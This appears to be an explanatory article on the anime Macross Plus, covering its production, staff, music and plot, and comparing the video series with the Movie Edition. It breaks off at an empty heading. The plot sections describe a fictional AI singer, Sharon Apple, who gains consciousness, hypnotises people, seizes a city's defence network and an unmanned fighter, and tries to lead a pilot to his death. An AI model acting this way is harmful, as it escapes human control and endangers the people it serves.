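# Macross Plus (1994): how it was made, who made it, and its story of an artificial singer

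## How Macross Plus was made and who made it

Macross Plus is a four-part Japanese science-fiction animation that Bandai Visual released on home video in 1994 and 1995. Its creator, Shōji Kawamori, designs robots and aircraft and also writes and directs. In the story, set in 2040, two test pilots compete to have their rival fighters adopted, while an artificial pop star called Sharon Apple escapes human control. Kawamori later recut the series for cinemas as the Movie Edition.

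### The first Macross and its sequels

*Macross Plus* is a sequel to *The Super Dimension Fortress Macross*, a television series of 1982 and 1983. In that series, humans rebuild a giant alien warship that crashed on Earth, and the Zentradi, an alien warrior race, come looking for it. The ship escapes into space with a whole town of civilians inside. Its pilots fly variable fighters, aircraft that can change into humanoid robots. One of the townspeople, Lynn Minmay, becomes an idol singer, which in Japan means a young pop performer whom an agency trains and markets for personality at least as much as for voice. Her singing shakes the Zentradi, who know only war, badly enough that some change sides, and it helps end the fighting.

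Kawamori was still a student when he worked on the series. He told Osmond (2019), in *Shoji Kawamori*, that the town inside the ship and the war solved by song were both his ideas, along with the Valkyrie, the series' first variable fighter. Some viewers could not accept a girl singing in the middle of a war. The series did well all the same, and in 1984 Kawamori, aged 24, directed a cinema version, *Do You Remember Love?*

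The first full sequel, *Macross II*, came out in 1992 without Kawamori's involvement. It was an original video animation (OVA), made for sale on tape or disc without first running on television or in cinemas. *Macross Plus* is also an OVA, and the format affected what Kawamori could include. He told Osmond that he made it for people who had seen the first series and were now ten years older, so he did not have to worry about the content.

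### Where the project came from

There are several accounts of how the project began, and most of them have no visible source. According to Macross Compendium's *Macross Plus*, a wiki page about the franchise, it began as a film script and became a four-part video only when it was rewritten. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry, *Macross Plus*, credits the scriptwriter, Keiko Nobumoto, with first conceiving it as a feature film. According to Otaku USA's *Macross Plus*, Kawamori wanted to make an animation about test pilots in the manner of *Top Gun*, but no studio would pay for it without a bankable name, so he wrote the idea into Macross. None of the three pages supports combining these accounts into a single story about a film that Kawamori could not fund.

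The only first-hand account is Kawamori's, from an interview in a book published in October 1995, which is available in English as Zimmerit's *Skies, Planes, and Macross Plus*. The interviewer asked whether the backers had come to him after planning a Hollywood movie plus a television series. "Eh, something like that," Kawamori answered, adding that they had "dangled the cheese" and drawn him into something he had said he would not do again. He did not dispute the interviewer's mention of a Hollywood movie, but he confirmed no details about it.

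Earlier in the same interview, he said that he had a hard time getting anything accepted after the 1984 film. He thought ten proposals might be too few, so he wrote 20 or 30. One of them, a version of *Starship Troopers*, almost reached the scriptwriting stage. Throughout this time he had a standing offer to make another Macross whenever he liked, but he held off because he did not want to repeat himself.

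The money story is half right. Kawamori did struggle to get his own projects made, and the Macross name gave him a way to do it. But by his account the backers lured him into it, which is quite different from him slipping a story about test pilots into the franchise to get it funded. The claim that Macross Plus began as a film script may come from the talk of a Hollywood film, though nobody has shown the connection. The claim about Nobumoto is the weakest. In 2024 Kawamori told Comics Beat that he came up with the main story and the plotline and then handed them to her. She may well have written a film-length first draft, but it is unlikely that she conceived the work, unless Kawamori's memory is badly wrong.

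Some of the material was older than any of these negotiations. Nine years before Macross Plus, Shoji Kawamori had designed a new generation of variable fighters for "Advanced Valkyrie", a series that never came out. Anime News Network's *1985 Shoji Kawamori Interview translated online* (2000) pointed to an interview about that series as a source of insight into how Macross Plus came about.

The test pilots also suit Kawamori's tastes. In 1995 he said he liked experimental planes best, because they look odd and nobody knows how they will turn out. Once production costs and management are involved, he said, a plane "quickly loses its purity". He named the first Macross fighter after an American experimental bomber, the XB-70 Valkyrie, because its six engines had struck him when he saw them in a photograph. The contest in Macross Plus has a real counterpart in the US Air Force's Advanced Tactical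 Fighter programme, and one of the story's two prototypes, the YF-21, looks a good deal like the Northrop YF-23, which lost that competition.

### Two American journeys

Kawamori seems to have made two research trips to the United States, about a decade apart, and the English translation of the 1995 interview makes them easy to confuse. In the interview he describes a long tour that included Edwards Air Force Base in California, Cape Canaveral (where he watched a rocket carry up a weather satellite), NASA's centre at Huntsville, the aircraft collection at Wright-Patterson, musicals in New York and a show in Las Vegas. He says he went after making the previous television series and before the theatrical version. The translator tentatively suggests in brackets that these are *Macross 7* and the Movie Edition, which would date the tour to about 1995, when the video series was finished or nearly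 so.

That cannot be right, because at an air race on this tour Kawamori saw the aerobatic pilot Art Scholl fly, and Scholl died on September 16, 1985. Air & Space's *Airplanes of the Stars* confirms that he was killed in a camera aircraft during the filming of *Top Gun*. The series and film Kawamori meant must be the first Macross and *Do You Remember Love?*, which Skyward FM's *Aces at War 2011* (2019) dates to 1982 and 1984. RC Sport Flyer's *Art Scholl Delighted Airshow Fans for 25 Plus Years* recalls that Scholl performed at the Reno Air Races in 1983, so Reno in 1983 is a reasonable guess. In the translation, Kawamori calls this his most recent trip, which suggests a later date, but he also says that he had never been abroad before, which fits a man of 23 much better than the director he was in 1995.

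The tour still influenced Macross Plus. Kawamori modeled an office in the series on a photograph of a NASA room at Edwards, and based the look of Macross City on the landscape near Cape Canaveral, which he photographed while landing at Orlando. At the air show, he watched a pilot shut down both engines of a business plane, drop, climb again, roll and land in a crosswind. The pilot, called "Hooper" in the translation, was presumably Bob Hoover. Kawamori said the display gave him "a hint" for Macross Plus. He did not name a scene, but late in the story a pilot survives by cutting his engines and gliding.

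The second journey was for Macross Plus itself. Kawamori went with Ichirō Itano, the action director, who already had a type of shot named after him. An "Itano Circus" is a shot from inside a swarm of missiles, each twisting along its own course and trailing smoke. Itano traced the idea to a night on a beach when he rode his motorbike with fifty lit fireworks strapped to it.

Itano and Kawamori signed up with Air Combat USA, a school where civilians fly mock dogfights beside an experienced pilot. Itano recalled in Schoolgirl Milky Crisis' *Entering the Itano Circus* that each plane had a laser pointer, and that keeping the opponent in one's sights for three seconds scored a hit. He hit Kawamori six times. Then, to find out what fainting was like, he pulled the stick right back while his instructor shouted at him to stop. He estimated that he was unconscious for a minute. He threw up after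 landing, and a Bandai producer took him aside with coffee, paper and a pencil and told him to storyboard a blackout before he did anything else. Those drawings became the scene in the series where a pilot loses consciousness.

Itano's story of the flight has become somewhat exaggerated. He says he and Kawamori flew in jets at 10,000 metres, the height of an airliner. Talking in 2011 with a video-game art director and an F-15 pilot, Kawamori remembered an hour's instruction followed by a flight in an Italian plane with a piston engine. Itano himself has elsewhere described a propeller plane. Kawamori learned from the flight that a pilot in aerial combat spends surprisingly little time looking forward, which was perhaps more useful to a director than the dramatic details.

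### Two series at once, and the computer

The studio Triangle Staff produced the animation. Kawamori had meant to finish *Macross Plus* before starting on *Macross 7*, a television series for teenagers. The two productions overlapped, which he called grueling.

He was attempting relative realism in *Macross Plus*, but he questioned why anyone should try to get close to reality in a medium that people draw by hand and can deform at will. *Macross 7* gave him an outlet for these doubts. He made it "off-the-wall ridiculous", much closer to a comic, and he thought *Macross Plus* would have been harder to bear without that outlet.

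Kawamori's interest in degrees of realism also explains what he wanted from computer graphics, which Japanese animators then used sparingly. He said that he wanted a difference in feel, in the movement as much as in the image. Some computer-made shots would imitate drawn movement and others would not, so that he could place as many steps as he liked between realistic and cartoon motion. Then he could test how much of the gap between reality and unreality showed up on screen. Links Corporation made the computer images. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats the mixture of computer and drawn animation as a turning point for the medium. Kawamori was less impressed. He said that he had tested "a fusion of computers and animation", but that this was only an application, and he would rather have worked on the underlying invention.

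The animators still did most of the work in pencil. A single frame of a missile scene might need 70 or 80 missiles, each with its own trail, and Itano drew them by hand until he was sick of them.

Kawamori was also thinking of viewers abroad, since the backers were planning an English version. To illustrate what Japanese animators missed, he cited a moment in *RoboCop* when a colleague throws the robot policeman a set of car keys, and the robot catches them and starts the car himself. Kawamori argued that ordinary viewers see him as a character from then on. He thought a Japanese crew would have focused on the gadgetry of the driving. In Macross Plus he tried to convey information through action in the same way, so that viewers would learn what an aircraft could do by watching it fly.

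### Who directed it

Shinichirō Watanabe, who later became famous for *Cowboy Bebop*, had worked on production and storyboards at the studio Sunrise. He told the official *Matrix* website in 2003 that Macross Plus was his debut as a director; the interview survives as Matrix Fans' *Interview with Shinichiro Watanabe*. Macross Compendium lists Watanabe as director and Kawamori as co-director and mechanical designer, but the 1995 book lists Kawamori as chief director.

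Kawamori has given two accounts of how he and Watanabe divided the work, and they conflict over who handled the battles. In 2019 he told Full Frontal, a website about animation, that he had storyboarded the main aerial battles and Watanabe had storyboarded the rest. He checked angles and layouts and left the details to Watanabe. They ordered the music together, but Kawamori had the last word, and he also handled the editing and the voice recording. In 2024 he told Comics Beat that Watanabe had handled "the daily life and battle sequences" and had dealt with the studio day to day because Kawamori was busy with two productions.

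The 2019 version is more reliable on the storyboards because it is specific about them, while the later one is a quick answer at a group interview. Both could be true if Kawamori drew up the battles and Watanabe supervised them at the studio. Itano, whom neither answer mentions, is credited with choreographing the action.

By Watanabe's account, Kawamori had the final say. *Interview with Director Shinichiro Watanabe during Anime Festival Asia*, posted by vanpang (2013), records what he said through an interpreter in Singapore in 2012. He was a teenager when the first series aired, and he felt honoured by the offer to co-direct. When the two disagreed, he followed Kawamori, who had been a member of the original team. Whenever Watanabe went to consult him, Kawamori was busy with his Lego, which he uses to work out how a fighter turns into a robot. Watanabe named *Cowboy Bebop* as the first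 work on which he had a free hand. He still brought concerns of his own to Macross Plus, and told Osmond (2020), in *Shinichiro Watanabe*, that from this production on he was very conscious of having diverse characters.

### The script and the concerts

Watanabe brought in Keiko Nobumoto, according to All the Anime's obituary, *Keiko Nobumoto (1964-2021)*. She had graduated in 1987 from a school for animation writers run by Takao Koyama. In *The Humanist Legacy Of Keiko Nobumoto*, Bella B (2021) argues that Koyama's scripts make fantastic situations feel normal through character and dialogue. Nobumoto wrote all four parts of Macross Plus and later an accompanying novel. Kawamori's plot came first, and he credits her with filling out the characters and says she was particularly good at dialogue.

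That division matters when critics read the script as Nobumoto's personal statement. Bella B finds in it a feminist concern with how business turns women into goods, and credits Nobumoto. She may deserve the credit, since much of that concern depends on how the characters speak and behave, but the singer who is literally a product comes from the outline Kawamori says he handed over. Nobumoto gave few interviews, and her known remarks on method concern *Cowboy Bebop*. She modestly described her job there as objecting if the hero was given a line that was out of character. After her death, Watanabe told Full Frontal that she was "my best partner, one of a kind".

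Kōji Morimoto, an animator who had worked on the film *Akira* (1988), designed Sharon Apple's concert scenes, in which the singer appears as a hologram before a crowd. Macross Compendium credits the concert animation to "Mitsushi Morimoto", almost certainly the same man with his given name misread. Kawamori designed the variable fighters, and Kazutaka Miyatake, a colleague from the first series, designed the pilots' suits and the unmanned fighter, the Ghost X-9.

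### The music

Yoko Kanno had written music for video games and commercials but had little experience in animation when she took on the score. The flying and the human drama needed orchestral music, and Sharon Apple needed songs that an audience could believe were hits across the galaxy.

Kanno went to Tel Aviv to record the orchestral part with the Israel Philharmonic Orchestra, her first recording with an orchestra. One battle piece, "Dogfight", comes from a separate session with the Czech Philharmonic in Prague. The Tel Aviv recording also explains the name Gabriela Robin, credited as singer and lyricist on several songs. Fans had long suspected that Robin was Kanno herself. *Composer Yoko Kanno Hints at Gabriela Robin Name* (Loo, 2011) reported that when an interviewer raised the name in 2011, Kanno replied that Yitzhak Rabin was prime minister of Israel at the time of the recording,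 and that there was no more to it than that.

Yoko Kanno told Tomita (2014), in *Anime soundtracker Yoko Kanno*, that Sharon Apple drew her in at once because the character was a virtual idol, with no human performer on stage, who used music to control minds. Her reaction was "OK, let's brainwash some people!" Since musical fashions move in cycles, she guessed that the music of 2040 would be about two cycles ahead of her own day. For Sharon's songs, she kept what she thought would last and added pieces from elsewhere. She looped sections and put heavy reverberation on the low end of the beat to make listeners uneasy. In other places she borrowed the echo of a church organ, which makes people feel they are in the presence of something divine.

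Kanno said she was trying to make "a sonic weapon" and, in hindsight, had probably overdone it. One fan later wrote to her about joining the air force after hearing a song, and another about having thought of suicide while listening to Sharon Apple. Kanno said she became afraid of the power of sound. The letters show how seriously some listeners took an invented singer, but they are not evidence that the techniques work as she intended.

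Mako Hyōdō speaks Sharon's lines, and several vocalists sing her songs. "Gabriela Robin" sings "SANTI-U", the Mongolian singer Wuyontana sings "Pulse", and Melodie Sexton sings "Information High", a club track composed by the musician CMJK rather than Kanno. Some of the lyrics are in an invented language, which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction identifies as Zentradi. Kanno has described "SANTI-U" as sounding like a language without being one. Akino Arai sings "Voices", a quiet ballad in Japanese that belongs instead to Myung Fang Lone, the human woman behind Sharon's act.

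### Release

The first part went on sale in Japan on August 25, 1994, and the fourth on June 25, 1995. The first soundtrack album appeared in October 1994, and a separate disc presented four of the songs as Sharon Apple's own. Manga Entertainment released an English version in the United States and Britain in 1995 and 1996. Watanabe, Nobumoto and Kanno worked together again on *Cowboy Bebop* (1998), and Kawamori sat in on its first concept meeting.

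## The story of the video series: a fighter competition and an artificial singer

In 2040 humans have settled other planets. On Eden, the first of them, the military is running Project Super Nova to choose a new variable fighter to replace its current one, the VF-11. The two competing prototypes are the YF-19, which has ordinary hand controls, and the YF-21, which its pilot steers by thinking, through a direct link to his brain.

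Isamu Dyson is a superb but reckless pilot. After he disobeys orders in a fight with Zentradi rebels, his superiors send him to the New Edwards test centre on Eden, where he flies the YF-19. On the way in, he nearly hits the YF-21, flown by Guld Bowman, who is half human and half Zentradi and used to be his best friend.

Guld is an odd choice to fly an aircraft controlled by thought. He has inherited the Zentradi instinct for fighting and works hard to suppress it, as Osmond's 2023 essay on the film version points out. The YF-21 demands strict self-discipline from its pilot, according to the wiki TV Tropes. Anything that upsets Guld may therefore affect the controls.

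The third of the old friends is Myung Fang Lone. At school on Eden she was the singer, and she used to watch the two boys try to fly a home-made glider over the hills. The friendship broke up seven years before the story starts. Guld blames Isamu, and viewers do not learn what happened until the last part.

### The American contest behind Project Super Nova

The real counterpart of this competition, the US Air Force's Advanced Tactical Fighter programme, began in 1981 with a request to nine companies, seven of which submitted a total of 19 designs. Landis's *Flashback*, an official Air Force history, gives the later dates. On October 31, 1986, the Air Force chose Lockheed and Northrop to build prototypes. Northrop's YF-23 first flew on August 27, 1990, and Lockheed's YF-22 about a month later. On April 23, 1991, the Secretary of the Air Force announced that Lockheed had won, and its design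 became the F-22. Some of the companies not chosen in 1986 still took part as partners of the two finalists. Boeing and General Dynamics joined Lockheed, and McDonnell Douglas joined Northrop, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Northrop-McDonnell Douglas YF-23A Black Widow II*.

Both aircraft met the requirements. The Air Force preferred Lockheed because it was more confident that the company would manage the programme on time and within budget. Kawamori complained about this kind of consideration when he said that planes lose their purity.

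He borrowed the set-up of the American competition but changed the contest. In the series, the two prototypes fight each other, and an unmanned aircraft takes the contract from both at the end. The American prototypes never fought, and Landis records that they flew together only once, in formation, for 15 minutes.

Kawamori had the idea for a story about test pilots before the American contest between these two aircraft. In an interview about "Advanced Valkyrie", his unmade series of the mid-1980s, he described a plot set in America in the early 2000s, with test pilots at an organisation called NOVA. According to the translation on Macross World, he wanted to portray the pilots' emotions rather than focus on warfare, somewhat in the manner of *The Right Stuff*, Tom Wolfe's book about American test pilots and astronauts. The name Super Nova seems to come from that plan. The Air Force contest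 probably gave him the rivalry between two companies and the outline of one of the aircraft, the YF-21.

### How the feud wrecks the tests

Myung returns to Eden as the producer of Sharon Apple, who will give a concert there. Guld sees Myung on a broadcast in the base's mess hall and meets her at Star Hill, a place that he, Myung and Isamu all remember. He is hugging her when Isamu drives up with a date, Lucy McMillan. Guld throws Isamu to the ground, tries to punch him, and vows to stop him from destroying anything else.

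The quarrel between Isamu and Guld continues in their next test flight. Isamu is still flying a VF-11, since the YF-19 does not appear until the second part. Both men start remembering Myung when they should be concentrating. Guld wins in a sense by forcing Isamu down, but both aircraft plunge.

Then a fire breaks out at the concert hall with Myung inside. Sharon telephones both men to warn them, apparently without being told to. Isamu sets off on his motorbike, dodging the police, but he is too far away, and Guld carries Myung out before he arrives. Guld and Myung begin a brief relationship, which gives Isamu a grievance of his own.

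The YF-19 beats the YF-21 in most of the tests that follow. Guld replaces dummy ammunition with live rounds. The two pilots switch off their radios, chase each other across the test range, turn their fighters into robots and get into a fist fight. Guld, who is losing, shoots Isamu's aircraft at close range and puts him in hospital.

Sources disagree about whose gun Guld had loaded. In the scene list on IMDb, the film database, he tampers with the YF-21's own ammunition. In the version on Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis, he loaded Isamu's gun, then grabbed it and fired when Isamu had him pinned to the ground. The second account is more plausible because it would explain how Guld could pass the shooting off as an accident. He would have fired a gun that was not his and was supposed to contain blanks.

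Officers meet to decide what to do about Guld, but headquarters on Earth makes the question pointless by cancelling Project Super Nova. It has secretly developed the Ghost X-9, an unmanned, computer-controlled fighter that it considers better than both prototypes in every respect. Colonel Millard, the head of the test centre, has to tell the two pilots that the project is cancelled.

The Ghost's main advantage over Isamu's and Guld's fighters is that it has no pilot. A hard turn presses a pilot into the seat with several times his own weight and drains the blood from his head, so a manned fighter can turn only as hard as its pilot can bear. In the 1995 book interview, which Zimmerit published in English, Kawamori recalled being astonished on his American tour by the speed of the rocket carrying the weather satellite. He said it could accelerate at 20 times the force of gravity because no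 one was aboard. "Compared to them, shuttles are slugs," he said. He did not mention the Ghost in this connection.

### What Sharon Apple is

As the pilots lose their jobs to a machine, Myung secretly does work that the public credits to Sharon. Audiences believe Sharon is a finished artificial personality who sings, flirts and responds to a crowd on her own. She appears to them as a hologram, but the actual Sharon is a computer in a black box.

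Sharon Apple, the artificial singer, is unfinished because her programming lacks emotion. Myung, who gave up singing herself, secretly supplies it. During a concert she sits connected to the system, which picks up her brainwaves and uses them to drive the performance. Her job as Sharon's producer is a cover for this.

Descriptions of the series differ on how closely Sharon is connected to Myung. According to Osmond's essay, Sharon was created from Myung's brainwaves, while Apple TV's blurb for *Episode 4* says that Myung created Sharon. Fandom's page on Myung instead says that she used her brainwaves to control Sharon at concerts because Sharon's programming was incomplete. In the overview on TMDB, another film database, Sharon lacks only feelings. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also describes the program as incomplete, with Myung secretly supplying what is missing.

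The plot makes sense only on the narrower account. If the engineers had built Sharon out of Myung's mind, Sharon would have had emotions from the start, and they would have had no reason to connect Myung to her every night or to hide it. Myung did not build Sharon either, since the project has a lead scientist, Marge Gueldoa. The line of Myung's that fans quote most fits this account but does not settle the point. Alone at a dark window, she says "I hate your songs" and then "I hate my songs", speaking to Sharon as someone separate from herself but uncomfortably close.

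"Created from her brainwaves" is a poor description of how Sharon began, but it fairly describes what she becomes. By the last part she has a personality, and nearly everything in it came from Myung.

### What the chip changes

Marge wants to complete Sharon, so he installs an illegal chip that gives her consciousness. TMDB's overview calls the technique unstable as well as illegal. Sharon becomes self-aware shortly before her biggest concert, held in Macross City on Earth to mark thirty years since the armistice with the Zentradi. Myung has travelled there with the show, but Sharon no longer needs her.

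The chip gives Sharon a will, but her desires still come from Myung, whose emotions she has been running on. Myung has never got over Isamu, so Sharon wants him too. The cover text of the English release, preserved in The Animé Café's *Macross Plus OAV Episode 4*, describes Sharon as absorbing Myung's thoughts and twisting them. Because Isamu lives for danger, Sharon concludes that the way to love him is to give him the greatest thrill he has ever had, and she does not care that it will kill him.

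Sharon is a more peculiar villain than some summaries suggest. She wants to please an audience, as her makers built her to do, and one man in particular. She has no quarrel with humanity and does not seem to want power for its own sake. Myung might have felt the same pull and done nothing, because of fear, good sense or what happened seven years earlier, but Sharon received the feeling without the restraint.

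### How she takes the city

Sharon's performance entrances the crowd and the people who operate the Macross fortress, the old warship that stands over the city, while her computer network takes over the fortress's intelligence system. In The Animé Café's synopsis, she gains control of the whole defence network because she has hypnotised its human operators. Her song thus disarms the city from the inside, whereas a song ended a war in the first series.

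Sharon takes control of the Ghost X-9 along with everything else. The Ghost has no pilot, which is why headquarters chose it, and so whoever controls the network controls the aircraft. To take over a manned fighter, Sharon has to overcome its pilot, which she later manages with some effort.

Here the two plots become one. Each begins with a person doing a job through a machine: Guld flies with his brain connected to the YF-21, and Myung performs with hers connected to Sharon. In each case somebody in authority decides that the person is the weak component and builds a version without one. The Ghost makes Guld redundant, the chip makes Myung redundant, and within hours the second machine is giving orders to the first. (Isamu, who works his aircraft with his hands, is the only one of the three whose mind nobody has plugged into anything.)

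Sharon then shuts Myung up inside the fortress.

### Isamu and Guld on the way to Earth

Isamu knows none of this when he sets out. He wants to beat the Ghost at its debut, prove that fighters still need pilots, and go after Myung. He fakes the security camera footage, and he and Yang Neumann, the YF-19's young engineer and a gifted hacker, steal the fighter. They make a "fold", the Macross term for a faster-than-light jump through space.

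Guld chases them in the YF-21, the only aircraft that can catch them. In The Animé Café's synopsis, his superiors order him to take Isamu down, but in the English cover text, he sets off for a final battle after hearing that the trials are over. Both may be right, since Guld would hardly have resisted an order to shoot at Isamu.

The two fighters come out of the fold above Earth and run into missiles from the defence network, which Sharon now controls. The pilots get through and then attack each other, arguing about grudges from their schooldays. Guld finally gets a clear lock and fires a mass of missiles. The YF-19 disappears in the explosions. Guld believes he has killed his friend, and at that moment he remembers what he did.

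### The buried memory and the objection to it

Seven years earlier, Guld sexually assaulted Myung in a jealous rage as she grew closer to Isamu. He then repressed the memory and lived believing that Isamu had ruined everything. Myung never told him the truth.

Plot summaries are vague about the assault. TMDB's overview and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction call it an "accident", though it was deliberate, and Disney's streaming service calls it "a certain incident". How far the assault went is less clear. IMDb's list refers to flashbacks of attempted rape, and Osmond, interviewing Kawamori in 2019, described it as an assault and possibly a rape.

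Osmond asked Kawamori whether, looking back, he thought the scene might have gone too far. Kawamori answered that the first series' viewers had grown up, and "therefore I didn't have to worry about the content."

That explains why he was free to include an assault, but not whether he handled it well, which is the more serious question. In his later essay, Osmond wrote that the moment shows far less than a notorious scene in the animated film *Wings of Honnêamise* and plays as operatic tragedy, with an orchestral crescendo as the truth comes out. The restraint counts in its favour. The plot also needs the memory, since without it Guld would have no reason to stop hating Isamu.

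The YF-19 then reappears, because Isamu had cut his engines and glided clear, and the two men make their peace in the air. Myung, whom Guld wronged, is a prisoner in the fortress below, and he dies without facing her. The series treats the assault chiefly as something that came between two friends, and Kawamori's answer about the age of the audience does not address that problem.

### How they stop the Ghost and Sharon

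Once they learn that Sharon is holding Myung, they divide the work. Guld takes on the Ghost, and Isamu goes for the fortress.

In the video series, Guld seems to blow up during his last fight with the Ghost, but he comes out of the explosion intact and fights on until a crash kills him and destroys the Ghost. Many accounts instead describe the cinema version, in which he switches off the limiters that protect him from his own aircraft, matches the Ghost's speed while the acceleration crushes his body, and rams it. IMDb lists the limiters, the long chase and the deliberate ramming as appearing only in the Movie Edition. Fandom describes the film's ending as "extended", so the two versions may share a little more than IMDb's list implies, but the lingering, gruesome death appears only in the film.

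Either way, the outcome is awkward support for Isamu's argument that fighters need pilots, because the man who beats the machine dies doing so. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that the series never decisively settles the question of pilotless weapons in favour of human beings.

Sharon meanwhile gets into the YF-19. She hypnotises Yang, who shoots at Isamu from the back seat and hits his helmet. Isamu ejects him and flies on alone, but then Sharon's voice takes hold of him too. She gives him the thrill she had in mind for him, an illusion in which she urges him to go faster and faster while the plane falls because he has stopped flying it.

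Myung has escaped her confinement, and she sings. Her voice reaches Isamu and breaks the illusion, as TV Tropes also describes. Isamu wakes, flies past the fortress's guns and destroys the central computer, and Sharon dies with it. The sun rises over the fortress, and Myung waves to him.

### The ban on artificial intelligence

The fourth part ends with the sunrise, hours after the fighting. It doesn't show the government banning the development of artificial intelligence or resuming Project Super Nova, although plot summaries often add both decisions at the end.

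The ban presumably comes from companion material in which the franchise's publishers set out the history between series. The revival of the project fits the later works, where production models of both prototypes appear as the VF-19 and VF-22. The ban fits less well, because later Macross sequels, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, show AI-controlled machines operating alongside human pilots. If the government did outlaw the technology, either the law had exceptions or it did not last.

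## What the Movie Edition changes

Kawamori had a cinema version ready two months after the fourth part went on sale. It runs 115 minutes, of which about 20 are new animation according to Macross Compendium, or 15 according to an Anime News Network listing for the American tape. By either count, more than four fifths of the film is footage from the video series. The four parts of the series run 37 to 40 minutes each, about two and a half hours in total, so the film leaves out roughly an hour of it.

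### Release and the first script

The Movie Edition reached Japanese audiences in stages in 1995, which is why sources give different release dates. According to Macross Compendium, it had its first public preview on August 27, opened in Nagoya on September 30, and reached Tokyo and the rest of Japan on October 7. *Macross Plus Movie to Screen in U.S. Theaters on December 14* (Mateo, 2021) gives an August opening, which must refer to the preview. Anime News Network's *Macross Plus Movie Edition* lists the same three dates as the Compendium, but its users edit the entry and may have copied them. Zimmerit says the film reached cinemas nearly two weeks before the companion book came out on October 20, which fits the October 7 date.

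The film screened with a *Macross 7* film at Macross Festival '95. In November it played at the Tokyo Fantastic Film Festival alongside *Ghost in the Shell* and *Memories*, according to Osmond, who cites a British newspaper report. The American distributor cancelled a cinema release planned for late 1996 and put out a subtitled tape in April 1997. American cinemas finally showed the film for one day in December 2021.

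Macross Compendium states that the film's story, including its longer ending, follows the script treatment that preceded the four-part version. Fandom's *Macross Plus Movie Edition* says more cautiously that the film is closer to the story first planned. Neither quotes the treatment or says which scenes it contained apart from the ending. The claim is believable for the ending but hard to credit for the film as a whole, because Kawamori was working mostly with footage that animators had drawn for the four-part version.

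He also had a habit of turning series into films. He told Osmond in 2019 that he could not bear to stay in the same format all the time and enjoyed working between formats. He had already retold the first Macross for the cinema, with all-new animation, and he later reworked two more Macross series into films. So he might well have recut *Macross Plus* even if no old script had existed.

Macross World's *This is Animation Series* describes the companion book as 98 pages on the Movie Edition, with interviews with Kawamori, the computer graphics director, the art director and two producers. But in Kawamori's interview, which Zimmerit translated, nobody asks him why he changed a scene. The fullest comparisons of the two versions are lists that fans wrote for IMDb and Fandom, and the best check on them is the reviews. The lists match on most of the large changes but differ on the montage of test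 flights from the second part, which is gone according to IMDb and still there according to Fandom. Coop Bicknell, who reviewed a 2024 Blu-ray set of both versions for Anime News Network, says that the film drops much of the competition, so perhaps a shortened montage survives.

### Less preparation for the machines

The film opens with Isamu already flying the YF-19. He lets it free-fall and then makes a risky high-speed landing, while Guld, in the control room, remembers Isamu stealing a plane when they were young and using it to draw a pterosaur in the sky. The film cuts the battle with Zentradi rebels, the fist fight between the two prototypes and the officers' meeting about Guld.

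Sharon's story loses material too. Kawamori cut the preparations for her stadium concert, which let viewers see her as equipment that a crew has to set up. Yang, the young engineer, also appears less. He is the only character who is simply curious about how Sharon works. Silver Emulsion's *Macross Plus: Movie Edition* regrets his reduced role because he is obsessed with hacking into her AI.

Opus' *Macross Plus at 25* (2020) prefers the film but concedes that the series does better at developing Sharon's growing intelligence and the secret programme behind the Ghost. The Ghost's appearance, in particular, makes more sense in the series. Silver Emulsion, which prefers the series, adds that the hypnotism at the end, already vague in the series, is vaguer in the film. The two reviews prefer different versions but agree that the film explains its machines less well, so they are probably right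 about that.

### A thought that the aircraft carries out

One of the cuts affects the AI story in a way that the fan lists do not mention. In the series, Isamu ends up in hospital because Guld deliberately loaded live rounds. The film has no live rounds or shooting, and Isamu is injured instead in the earlier flight, when Guld forces him into the ground. He is in the old VF-11 because, according to Fandom, his reckless flying has put the YF-19 in for repairs.

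According to DVD Talk's review of *Macross Plus: Movie Edition*, Guld briefly thinks during that flight about how easy it would be to harm Isamu. Because the YF-21 is controlled by thought, it carries out an idea that he might not have acted on with manual controls.

The crash also happens at the end of the first part of the series, but there Isamu is barely hurt and the shooting soon overshadows it. In the film, the crash causes the injury that matters. This makes Guld's aircraft much more like Sharon, since each machine takes a feeling from the person connected to it and acts on it without that person's restraint. DVD Talk's reviewer thinks the film spells out the moral, that people bring their emotional flaws to whatever they build, and is not much impressed by it. Kawamori may only have wanted to save time, or to make Guld easier to like. Opus does find Guld easier to like and counts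 this in the film's favour. Whatever the reason, the two plots are more closely linked in the film.

The other change before Sharon's takeover is in how Isamu responds to the fire at the concert hall. In the series, he is at a computer monitor, pressing the letter M over and over, when he gets Sharon's warning, and he sets off at once. In the film, he has just woken up in bed with Lucy, and he ignores the call. Osmond takes this as a deliberate attempt to scandalise viewers. It also briefly makes Sharon look better than Isamu, because she tries to get Myung rescued and he does not. Most of Lucy's other new scenes have nothing to do with the AI. In one, on a dock at night, Isamu tells her how flying feels.

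### More of Sharon's show

The largest addition to Sharon's part is the song "Wanna Be an Angel", which she performs at the Macross City concert while flying through the whole city in new animation. According to Fandom, this replaces the end of the third part and the song "Pulse" at the start of the fourth. It leads into "Information High", which plays as she takes control and has a longer montage than in the series. Gundam Anime Blog's *Macross Plus: The Movie* (2015) also mentions the longer takeover. Silver Emulsion liked some of the new concert footage but found the added computer graphics "pretty dire", especially next to the painted backgrounds a few minutes earlier.

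Akino Arai sings both "Wanna Be an Angel" and "Voices", Myung's ballad, so in the film the takeover of the city begins in the voice that viewers otherwise know as Myung's singing voice. This fits the story, because Sharon is a machine that got its emotions from Myung. But it may be an accident of casting, since Arai sings other Sharon songs too and nobody involved has said that the link was intended.

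Viewers learn no more about what Sharon wants from these changes. Neither fan list includes any change to the illegal chip, Myung's part in supplying Sharon's emotions, or Sharon's idea that she should love Isamu by giving him a fatal thrill. The film does less to set Sharon up and gives her a longer performance, which makes her more impressive and harder to understand.

Sharon's attempt to hold on to Isamu is the change that comes closest to being new evidence about her. The film extends his trance with extra footage of him flying towards the fortress. Myung's voice alone wakes him in the series, but in the film Sharon then tries to take him back, and he smashes his head against the console to keep her from appearing. This makes Sharon's attachment to him look more stubborn, and Myung's song look a little less powerful, since Isamu needs pain as well. Gundam Anime Blog found the scene too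 short in the series and too long in the film, where it slows the pace right after Guld's death.

Fandom also reports that Sharon has "a final lament before dying", after the fortress comes down in the lake. If so, the lament is the film's one real addition to her inner life, because it shows her responding to her own death. But Fandom does not report what she says, and IMDb's list, which is more detailed on most points, mentions only faint, sombre music as the fortress lands. The two accounts give too little detail to support a new reading of the character.

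### Guld and the Ghost

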